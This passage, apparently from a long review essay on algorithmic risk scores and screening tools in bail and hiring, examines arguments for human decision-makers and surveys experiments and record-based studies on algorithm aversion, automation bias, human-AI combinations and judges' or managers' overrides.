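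The second and third premises are empirical, and neither is always true. Defendants can check how a PSA score was calculated, but they can't check a COMPAS score or a judge's impression of their character. Judges can also decide on a result first and find respectable reasons afterwards, without realising it. Officials often give no reasons at all, in cases Huq cites such as police stops in the street and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case.

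He adds that people did their reasoning earlier, when they designed the tool. That is true, but their reasons are general. They explain why a court counts pending charges, but they don't help a defendant whose pending charge is a clerical error.

A judge's stated reason is useful even when it is a rationalisation. An appeal court can test it against the record, and a judge who has said that a steady job weighs in favour of release will find it awkward to ignore the next defendant's steady job. These benefits require a person whom others can question, which the PSA does not provide even though its table of points gives a clearer explanation than most judges do.

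A human signature does not guarantee any of this. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment-benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a recommendation with its own analysis of the claim. A human referee reviews the draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

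Under such a plan, a claimant gets a full set of reasons signed by a person who may have done very little of the reasoning. The referee also has a motive to sign, because disagreeing leads to an inquiry. The argument from reasons, if it holds, supports giving a person time to work through the evidence, and five minutes is unlikely to be enough for a transcript.

Greater accuracy weakens the argument if reasons serve only to expose mistakes like the one about Taylor, since reasons then matter less as mistakes become rarer. On Vredenburgh's account, reasons would keep their value even if the tool were perfectly accurate, because a claimant whom it rightly refuses still needs to know why.

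### Judging someone as an individual

Many people object to a score because it treats them as one of a type. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) traces this objection to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Writing about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues that a predictive algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population, and that this is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

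Besides its moral premise, the argument assumes that tools can only generalise and that people can do something else. The first assumption is close to true by definition for a statistical score. The second is empirical and doubtful. A judge who thinks "he has a job and a family here, so he'll come back" is generalising about men with jobs and families, from a smaller and less tidy sample than the one behind the PSA. Huq notes that a machine might receive individual evidence while a human relies on statistics, so the difference is not inherent to machines and humans.

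He does see some merit in the objection, and uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain it. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, believes on that basis that the screen is blue now. A friend walking past looks at the screen and believes it is blue. If the screen turns out to have been red, the owner was merely unlucky, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight or attention. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's colour at that moment.

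Courts have good reason to require evidence about that person in particular before they blame somebody for a past act. If punishment depended on statistics about similar people, obeying the law would not protect you from it, and the threat of punishment would no longer deter. Huq thinks this argument does not apply to predictions, because nobody can observe a future act. A bail judge can only estimate what a defendant will do. This seems right about the evidence, though it will not console a defendant who is jailed because of what other people with similar records did.

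### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgement on grounds other than accuracy. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror can imagine herself in the defendant's place, which makes the verdict an act of self-rule among citizens. A machine is never a defendant, so its verdict cannot have this quality. Their later article describes this as a reason to keep some decisions in human hands even if machines become superior in every utilitarian sense. They allow, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

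Nobody disputes the argument's only factual premise, that machines cannot change places with the people they judge, so critics have to attack the moral premise. They could argue that role reversal is valuable because it produces other goods, such as restraint in those who hold power and equal concern for those who don't. If a legal system could secure these for defendants in some other way, it might not need judges who could themselves be put on trial. Defenders would then have to show that role reversal matters in itself.

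Human judges could also trade places with defendants mostly in theory. A judge with a salary and a clean record is very unlikely to spend a night in the county jail waiting for a bail hearing. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their central case, and it fits their argument better because jurors come from the public and return to it. Hiring managers come closer to the ideal of role reversal than judges do, since nearly all of them have applied for jobs and will again. But hiring is not an act of democratic self-rule, so it is unclear whether the argument covers it.

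### A right to a human decision

People who make these complaints often demand a right to a human decision. Huq's article makes the fullest case against that right. He takes it to mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified it, since people already shape every tool.

Huq then asks whether this second look would help the people who invoke it. People whom the machine classified correctly (he calls them Elizabeth Taylors) will appeal along with the Catherine Taylors, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart. People with money, education and time are likely to appeal more often. Huq thinks that restricting appeals to people who narrowly missed the threshold would not solve the problem, because the reviewer would still face a mixture of true and false stories.

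In a hypothetical example, a tool refuses housing to 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A hundred appeal, of whom 30 deserve housing and 70 don't. If the reviewer decides 70 per cent of each group correctly, the review corrects 21 wrongful refusals but creates 21 wrongful grants. The total number of mistakes does not change, the review has cost money, and 20 people who deserved housing never appealed.

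But that total treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If leaving an eligible family without housing is worse than housing an ineligible one, preventing 21 mistakes of the first kind is worth making 21 of the second. Huq rightly insists that the second kind also does harm, because the home could have gone to somebody who needed it, and in bail the result may be a violent crime. But he does not show that the two harms are equal, and his argument from error rates needs them to be at least roughly so. A legislature could accept everything he says about human error and still want appeals wherever a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval.

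Huq also doubts that human review is kinder. A hearing before a hurried official can be humiliating, and some people may prefer an impersonal process that does not expose their failings to a stranger. He adds that preferring human judgement for its own sake can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

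He tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a tool that has sound training data and meets industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* broadens this to a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decision-makers may fade. Such a right would give people like Taylor a better chance of a correct decision, but if the tool still made a mistake about her, the right would not give her anyone to talk to, and audits of the whole system could take years to find the mistake. Human review also fails to correct a tool's mistakes if the reviewer misses them, which is Ben Green's main criticism of oversight rules.

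Whether a moral claim should become a recognised right is partly a political question. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have justified new human rights and finds that three things mattered: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Huq's critique addresses the first two but not political support, and lawmakers could adopt the right simply because enough people want it.

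### One tool for every employer

An employer who refuses to interview anyone whose surname begins with K is being foolish, but those applicants can apply elsewhere. If every employer buys software that applies the same rule, they have nowhere else to apply. This argument from scale has a moral premise, that shutting someone out of a whole field of work does serious harm and needs a serious justification. It also has an empirical premise, that a shared tool repeats its mistakes about the same people while separate recruiters make different mistakes.

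Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten firms, each of which has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the firms err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 30 per cent. The expected number of wrongful rejections is three in both cases, so a study that measured only the average error rate would find no difference.

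Recruiters do not judge independently, however, because many prejudices are old and widely shared. If most recruiters distrust an accent, a foreign degree or a five-year gap for childcare, most employers will reject the same people even without software. The argument from scale therefore holds only if shared software makes this overlap worse, which it may well do where a few vendors dominate the market. Buying from rival vendors is only a partial cure, because tools trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

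Even if the empirical premise is true, it does not follow that a human should decide. Employers could use several different tools, or randomly select some low-ranked applicants for interviews. A more accurate shared tool would wrongly reject fewer people, but every firm using it would still reject those people. Nor would greater accuracy help someone whom the tool correctly ranks slightly below the other applicants at every firm. The argument is much weaker in court, where a defendant has one case before one judge and can't apply elsewhere, and where treating people alike across a state is usually considered a virtue.

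### Predictions that should not drive decisions

Wang and colleagues go further than asking for a human in the process. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that any such system is illegitimate unless its developers can justify it. Their reasoning is that a prediction justifies a decision only if acting on it serves the decision-maker's real goal, and they make the empirical claim that in practice it usually doesn't.

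Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem where the best response follows from a prediction alone. They are responding to economists who have argued that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Bail is different because setting a higher amount can itself make a new offence more likely. A judge also can't tell from a prediction that someone will miss court whether to jail them or help them get there, and Wang and colleagues argue that relying on prediction steers courts towards jail.

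They also doubt that the tools predict the right thing. Arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Employers care about good work but predict what they can count, such as sales, retention after a year or client ratings. A tool may also be used in conditions unlike those in its data. They report that in some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so a threshold based on that data leads to too many detentions.

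Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems for close study. They found evidence for all seven of their objections in all eight cases, but they counted partial as well as concrete evidence. They also tested developers' claims rather than comparing the tools with the officials who would otherwise decide. They acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased.

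That last concession points to the best reply. Bail judges without a score must still consider whether a defendant will return, and they will guess, using arrests as evidence just as the tool does. The objection that jail is the wrong response to a likely missed hearing therefore applies to the bail system with or without a score. It supports giving defendants reminders or a lift to court, and a score might help decide who gets them.

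A better tool would answer only some of these objections. It could remain accurate when the place or population changes. But even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would still be predicting arrests, and the judge would still have to decide what to do about them. Huq would respond to such flaws by improving the tool, while Wang and colleagues would keep it out of use until its developers had justified its use. This difference determines whether defendants and applicants are subject to a tool's mistakes before anyone knows whether it does better than the people it advises.

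## Laboratory experiments on following and rejecting algorithmic advice

A tool that predicts better than a judge improves the judge's decisions only if the judge can tell when to follow it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers study both errors by giving people the same task and varying the advice.

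### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do as students, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts on the same kind of task and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether the bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

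In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly before using them. These participants were far more likely to choose the model, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. A court could apply this by letting judges move a recommendation up or down one level. Some changes would be mistakes, but the limit would keep them small, and judges might otherwise ignore the recommendation entirely.

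Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and gave a second estimate. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, although the number was the same. Researchers usually measure the effect of advice like this:

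weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and revises the estimate to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

These results are compatible because the experiments were set up differently. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, and had to choose either the model or their own judgement for all their forecasts. Logg's participants usually had no track record to go on and could move part of the way towards the advice. Logg also mainly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, rather than with the participant's own judgement.

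One person can therefore show both tendencies. Suppose she raises her estimate from 40 to 50 when an algorithm suggests 60, but only to 46 when other people suggest the same number. She trusts the algorithm more than she trusts other people. If the right answer is 62, though, she would have been even closer if she had adopted the algorithm's figure.

In later experiments, from 2020 and 2022, an algorithm's early errors also made people sceptical and led them to underuse it afterwards (cited in Wang and Baiocchi, 2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*). Because of selective labels, bail judges can see a tool's mistakes only among the people they release. They might therefore lose trust mainly in recommendations to release, but Dietvorst's experiments cannot confirm this because his participants saw errors of every kind.

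### Risk scores and hypothetical defendants

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked laypeople to predict how defendants would behave, with or without an algorithm's assessment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, people who saw the assessment predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effects on high-risk defendants differed by race. Leaving race out of a tool's inputs therefore does not guarantee that people will respond to its scores in the same way for defendants of different races.

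In another 2019 experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This figure may understate the advice's influence, because it includes cases where the algorithm agreed with participants' first answers and gave them no reason to change. If the algorithm disagreed with participants in, say, 28 of 100 cases, 7 changes would mean that they gave way in a quarter of those disagreements.

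Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) tested judges instead of laypeople. The judges read about a hypothetical offender described as relatively poor or relatively affluent, and some also received a risk assessment. Judges without the assessment were less likely to jail the poor offender than the affluent one, while judges who received it were more likely to jail the poor offender. The assessment raised the likelihood of jail for the poor offender and lowered it for the affluent one, so comparing only overall imprisonment rates could have hidden both effects.

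One explanation is that poverty can make an offender seem less to blame but also more likely to reoffend, and a risk score may lead judges to think more about reoffending. But the judges sentenced on paper, in one kind of case, and might respond differently to a defendant in person.

Judges may also use less of the information in front of them than they think. In a 2001 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of the participants. If a judge decides this way, a score could bring in factors that the judge would otherwise neglect. It could also replace one of the two factors the judge was using, which would be a loss if the tool lacked it.

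In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a language model would decide a case by giving GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges by rewording the prompts, but failed.

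The experiment does not settle which approach is better. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes Posner and Saran's suggestion that judges' departures from the rules may be a strength, which is close to the argument for mercy. But judges do not always depart from rules for good reasons. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner has described a later experiment about which jurisdiction's law applies to a case, in which human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

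GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have replaced it, so whether other models behave similarly matters more than its exact behaviour. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so it could not show that a model did better than that average. These comparisons also do not show whether judges would follow a model's advice, because the judges decided without seeing its answers.

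### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills. The recruiters had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone when choosing whom to interview, so he could check every decision, including rejections. This avoids the selective labels problem.

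At random, recruiters had either no tool or one that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time, and their instructions gave the figure. The two weaker tools were prediction models that software engineers had built for a 2020 study, not language models. The best one simply reported the right answer. After 12 practice applications with feedback, each recruiter judged 32 more without it, for a bonus of up to $20. These are the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, adjusted for differences between the groups:

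| Tool | Decisions that followed the tool | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85 per cent tool did worse than those with the 75 per cent tool because they stopped paying attention. The evidence on accuracy is weak. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differ by only one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the tools had the same effect. The gap is clearer on a ten-point measure that also rewards justified confidence, but its statistical significance is borderline. The evidence on attention is stronger. Recruiters with the 75 per cent tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no tool, while recruiters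 with the 85 per cent tool spent no extra time.

The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85 per cent tool would have done far better without the recruiters. For every 100 applications, their overrides lost about 11 more correct answers than they gained. Overrides by recruiters with the 75 per cent tool gained about as many correct answers as they lost. Recruiters with the best tool overrode it about 15 per cent of the time, despite knowing that it was almost always right. The experiment is best known as evidence of over-reliance, but rejecting good advice reduced these recruiters' accuracy more than over-reliance did.

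Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates the better tool had selected and "pleased" with the other tool's choices. They were also told that the better tool had made "a few" mistakes and the other "some". These descriptions may have affected the recruiters' effort as much as the numbers did. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously.

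Dell'Acqua's explanation for the loss of attention is a mathematical model. A recruiter can accept the tool's verdict or pay a cost *C*, in time and effort, to study the application and find the right answer. With a correct decision worth 1, the effort is worthwhile only if the tool's estimate that the candidate is good enough, *P*, leaves enough doubt:

*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

Suppose the effort cost is 0.2, so the recruiter studies an application only if the tool's estimate is between 20 and 80 per cent. A tool with calibrated estimates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent would be right 75 per cent of the time if used alone. The recruiter accepts its recommendation in the 40 per cent of cases where the estimate is outside the 20 to 80 range. A tenth of those recommendations are wrong, so 4 decisions in 100 are mistakes. The recruiter would make no mistakes with a useless tool, because they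 would study every application, or with a perfect tool, because its recommendations would always be right. The accuracy of the recruiter's decisions therefore falls at first as the tool improves, and then rises.

The model also implies that algorithm aversion can be useful, since someone who underrates the tool checks more of its work. But both results depend on effort being very effective. Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that effort always produces the right answer, and says the same tension would remain if it only helped. In his experiment, recruiters working without a tool were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so closer reading had little chance of beating a tool that was right in 85 per cent of cases. The model seems to better describe a judge who can open a police affidavit and find a decisive fact missing from the score.

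### Biased recommendations

Human reviewers are supposed to notice and correct a tool's bias if it favours one race. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment with 528 people in the United States. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read about a job and choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Asian, black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Candidates' names and their memberships of student and cultural associations indicated their race.

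Each participant first chose without advice, then saw three sets of simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of bias. Because they had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more from one group than the other. For high-status jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | Chance of choosing more white candidates |
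|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. At that level, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the tool's preferences. When the tool recommended only one group, participants followed it a little less closely, but their choices still shifted a long way towards that group. Rating the recommendations as poor did not reliably prevent this shift. Among people who did so, those who saw only non-white candidates recommended for high-status jobs were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without advice.

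The experiment shows that recommendations strongly affect close decisions. It does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate, because the researchers matched the four qualified candidates. A participant who couldn't choose between them lost nothing by following the tool, and may have assumed that its recommendation was based on useful information. Close decisions still matter, because an employer who always settles them in favour of one race is discriminating. A reviewer who sees five candidates at a time may have little chance to notice the pattern, which would be much easier to find in records of hundreds of decisions.

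Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the same research team, uses these results to argue that policies requiring human involvement do not adequately address such bias. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers who see a few similar candidates and a recommendation. It did not test reviewers who knew the tool's overall selection rates or had a reason to suspect it.

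Training might help, but the evidence is tentative. Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first appeared to increase choices that went against racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

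### When a person and a tool beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To combine experiments with different scoring systems, the paper expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations.

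Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Green and Chen's participants fit this pattern, as do Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85 per cent tool. Which comparison matters depends on whether the decision can be automated. If the law requires a judge to decide, a court needs to know whether the judge does better with the tool than without it. An employer that is free to automate a screening test also needs to know whether its recruiters would make the tool's results worse.

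The average conceals a large difference between two kinds of experiments:

| Who did better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 better |
| AI | 0.54 worse |

One of the pooled studies used the same interface and participant population for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

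If this explanation is right, people are worst at spotting a tool's errors in the tasks where the tool outperforms them. That would weaken the usual case for oversight, in which a person catches the errors of a tool that is better overall. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiments did not randomize whether the person or the AI was better at a task, and other differences between the tasks may be responsible. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined account for only part of the variation.

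Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. Explanations may still help with some tasks. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult. But a court or employer should not assume that adding an explanation to a score will make people use the score well.

In most of the results, people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in bail and shortlisting decisions. On these tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). Open-ended tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero but was significantly better than the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over, while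 in decision experiments the person and the AI usually both do the whole task.

Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The pooled evidence therefore provides little information about arrangements in which software conducts an interview and a recruiter makes the decision. It mostly concerns people who receive a machine's answer and decide whether to accept it.

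The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which date from 2020 to 2023, predate most of the recent progress in language models. Better models would probably move some tasks from the first row of the table to the second, where human involvement has tended to reduce accuracy. Newer tools might also present advice in ways that help people use it, which these experiments could not test.

### Stakes, experience, caseload and blame

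Because experimenters assign advice at random, they can identify what causes deference. Logg changed only the supposed source of a number, and Wilson and colleagues changed which race the tool preferred. These causes are harder to identify from court records because a judge who agrees with a score may have reached the same view independently. But courts and personnel departments differ from experimental settings in ways that could change the results.

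Laypeople in risk experiments usually see a list of the same relevant facts that the algorithm uses. Leaving out the private information and distractions of a real hearing could make human judgement look either worse or better than it is. Some experiments also tell participants after each prediction whether they were right, but bail judges don't get this immediate feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people predicted considerably worse in studies without it.

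Experience seems to make people rely less on algorithms in some settings, but this helps only when their own judgement is good enough. Logg found that professionals relied on algorithms less than laypeople did. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters gained more than others from the 75 per cent accurate tool but less from the perfect one, because they were more inclined to trust themselves. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that hiring experience made no detectable difference. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening (2024)* cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who distrust AI may accept its feedback when its recommendations are inconsistent.

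The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked for about an hour, and the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study for about 25 minutes. A recruiter who uses a tool every day for a year may come to trust it too much, learn its weaknesses or stop noticing it. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

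Participants who answered wrongly lost at most part of a small bonus. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice may face public anger if that person commits a violent crime, while a judge who follows the advice can point to the score. Fear of blame could therefore make judges more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but personal responsibility could also make them check the evidence more carefully. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, and in practice judges often override risk scores.

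## Past decisions compared with what the tool would have chosen

Researchers can use records of past decisions by judges and hiring managers to study what would have happened if a tool had decided instead. These decisions had real stakes, unlike most decisions in experiments. But nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas Dell'Acqua knew how good each applicant in his experiment was at maths.

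### How well the scores predict

The simplest use of the records is validation, or checking whether released people with higher scores got into trouble more often. Sarah Desmarais and colleagues did this in a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Sentencing tools range from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

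The AUC measures only ranking. A tool could rank defendants well and still overstate everyone's risk, so researchers also need to check calibration. If a tool gives a group of people a 10 per cent chance of reoffending, about 10 per cent of them should reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Calibration matters for any court that sets a threshold, because a rule to detain people above a 20 per cent risk makes little sense if only 8 per cent of those scored at 20 per cent would reoffend.

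The best-known dispute over validation concerns race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The vendor replied that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would reoffend. Suppose also that, in both groups, 60 per cent of people rated high risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those rated low risk do. The tool must then rate 75 of every 100 people in the first group as high risk, and 25 of every 100 in the second. It wrongly flags 30 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (60 per cent), but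 only 10 of the 70 in the second (14 per cent).

No imperfect tool can equalise both the vendor's measure of fairness and ProPublica's when the groups reoffend at different rates. The conflict is arithmetical, so a judge who sorted defendants into high and low risk would face it too. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of the 11 studies they reviewed found worse prediction for defendants of colour. Most of this research uses the vendor's measure, and the results might differ under ProPublica's.

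### Formulas and experts with the same facts

A tool that predicts only moderately well may still predict better than a person. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with professionals, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the professionals in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. Professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

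Kuncel and colleagues made the same comparison in 2013 for hiring and university admissions. When a formula combined the information about applicants, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance. When experts combined it, the correlation was 0.28, even though they knew the job and the organisation. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction.)

Both reviews mainly test how well people combine facts that a formula also uses. But a judge who overrides a score usually claims to know something the score leaves out. To test that claim, researchers have to look at decisions where the person had private information.

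### New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares judges' past decisions with the choices of a machine-learning model, using the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It is more complex than a points score like the PSA, and the judges never saw its predictions.

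The study got around selective labels by using differences in how lenient judges were. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges heard similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a hearing, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the algorithm to pick the 20 with the highest predicted risk to jail instead. If 9 of those 20 missed a hearing, only 9 of the remaining 70 did. That would be three fewer missed hearings than under the strict judge, with the same number of people released, and every outcome in the calculation comes from the record.

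The algorithm gets some human help in this comparison, because the lenient judge had already jailed 10 people, perhaps based on facts that the algorithm lacks. The method also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released any of those 10. To simulate replacing judges altogether, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume how jailed defendants would behave if released, so they repeated the simulation with different assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested.

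In the simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime, but not both. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means missing a hearing. The figures assume that every judge follows the algorithm in every case, which the laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect.

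The records also show that the judges misjudged risk. Above a certain level of predicted risk, a higher risk made little difference to a defendant's chance of release. Stricter judges jailed more people at all levels of risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people who faced a serious one as dangerous.

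Kleinberg and colleagues then built a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the same recorded facts. It reproduces the judges' habits, including the bad ones, but leaves out the influence of anything not in the record, such as a lawyer's plea or the judge's mood. This model did better than the judges, though it should have done worse if their private information had improved their decisions on balance. Some judges may still have had useful private information, but the noise in their decisions outweighed the benefit.

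Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's was clearly better in the kinds of cases where they made these mistakes. Whether replacing all their decisions was better depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

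### Managers who hired against a test

Employers can observe overrides more directly if they know which applicants a test favoured. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The firms' names and the exact job are confidential, but the work resembled data entry or answering calls. The test covered technical skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. An algorithm then rated 48 per cent of applicants green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. Managers saw the colours but could hire any applicant.

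The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so turnover was expensive. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant in the same pool went without a job:

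exceptions = (yellows hired × greens not hired) + (reds hired × greens and yellows not hired)

They then divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool, since a manager with few green applicants has little choice. Suppose 5 greens, 3 yellows and 2 reds apply for four jobs, and the manager hires 3 greens and 1 yellow. One yellow got a job while two greens did not, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both reds and two yellows would have made 22, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 2/22, or 9 per cent. The average exception rate in the study was 22 per cent.

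A manager may go against the test because of private information, such as an impressive interview, or because of bias or a mistaken belief. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. If private information were the only reason for exceptions, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers. The test also lengthened job tenure less at locations where managers made more exceptions.

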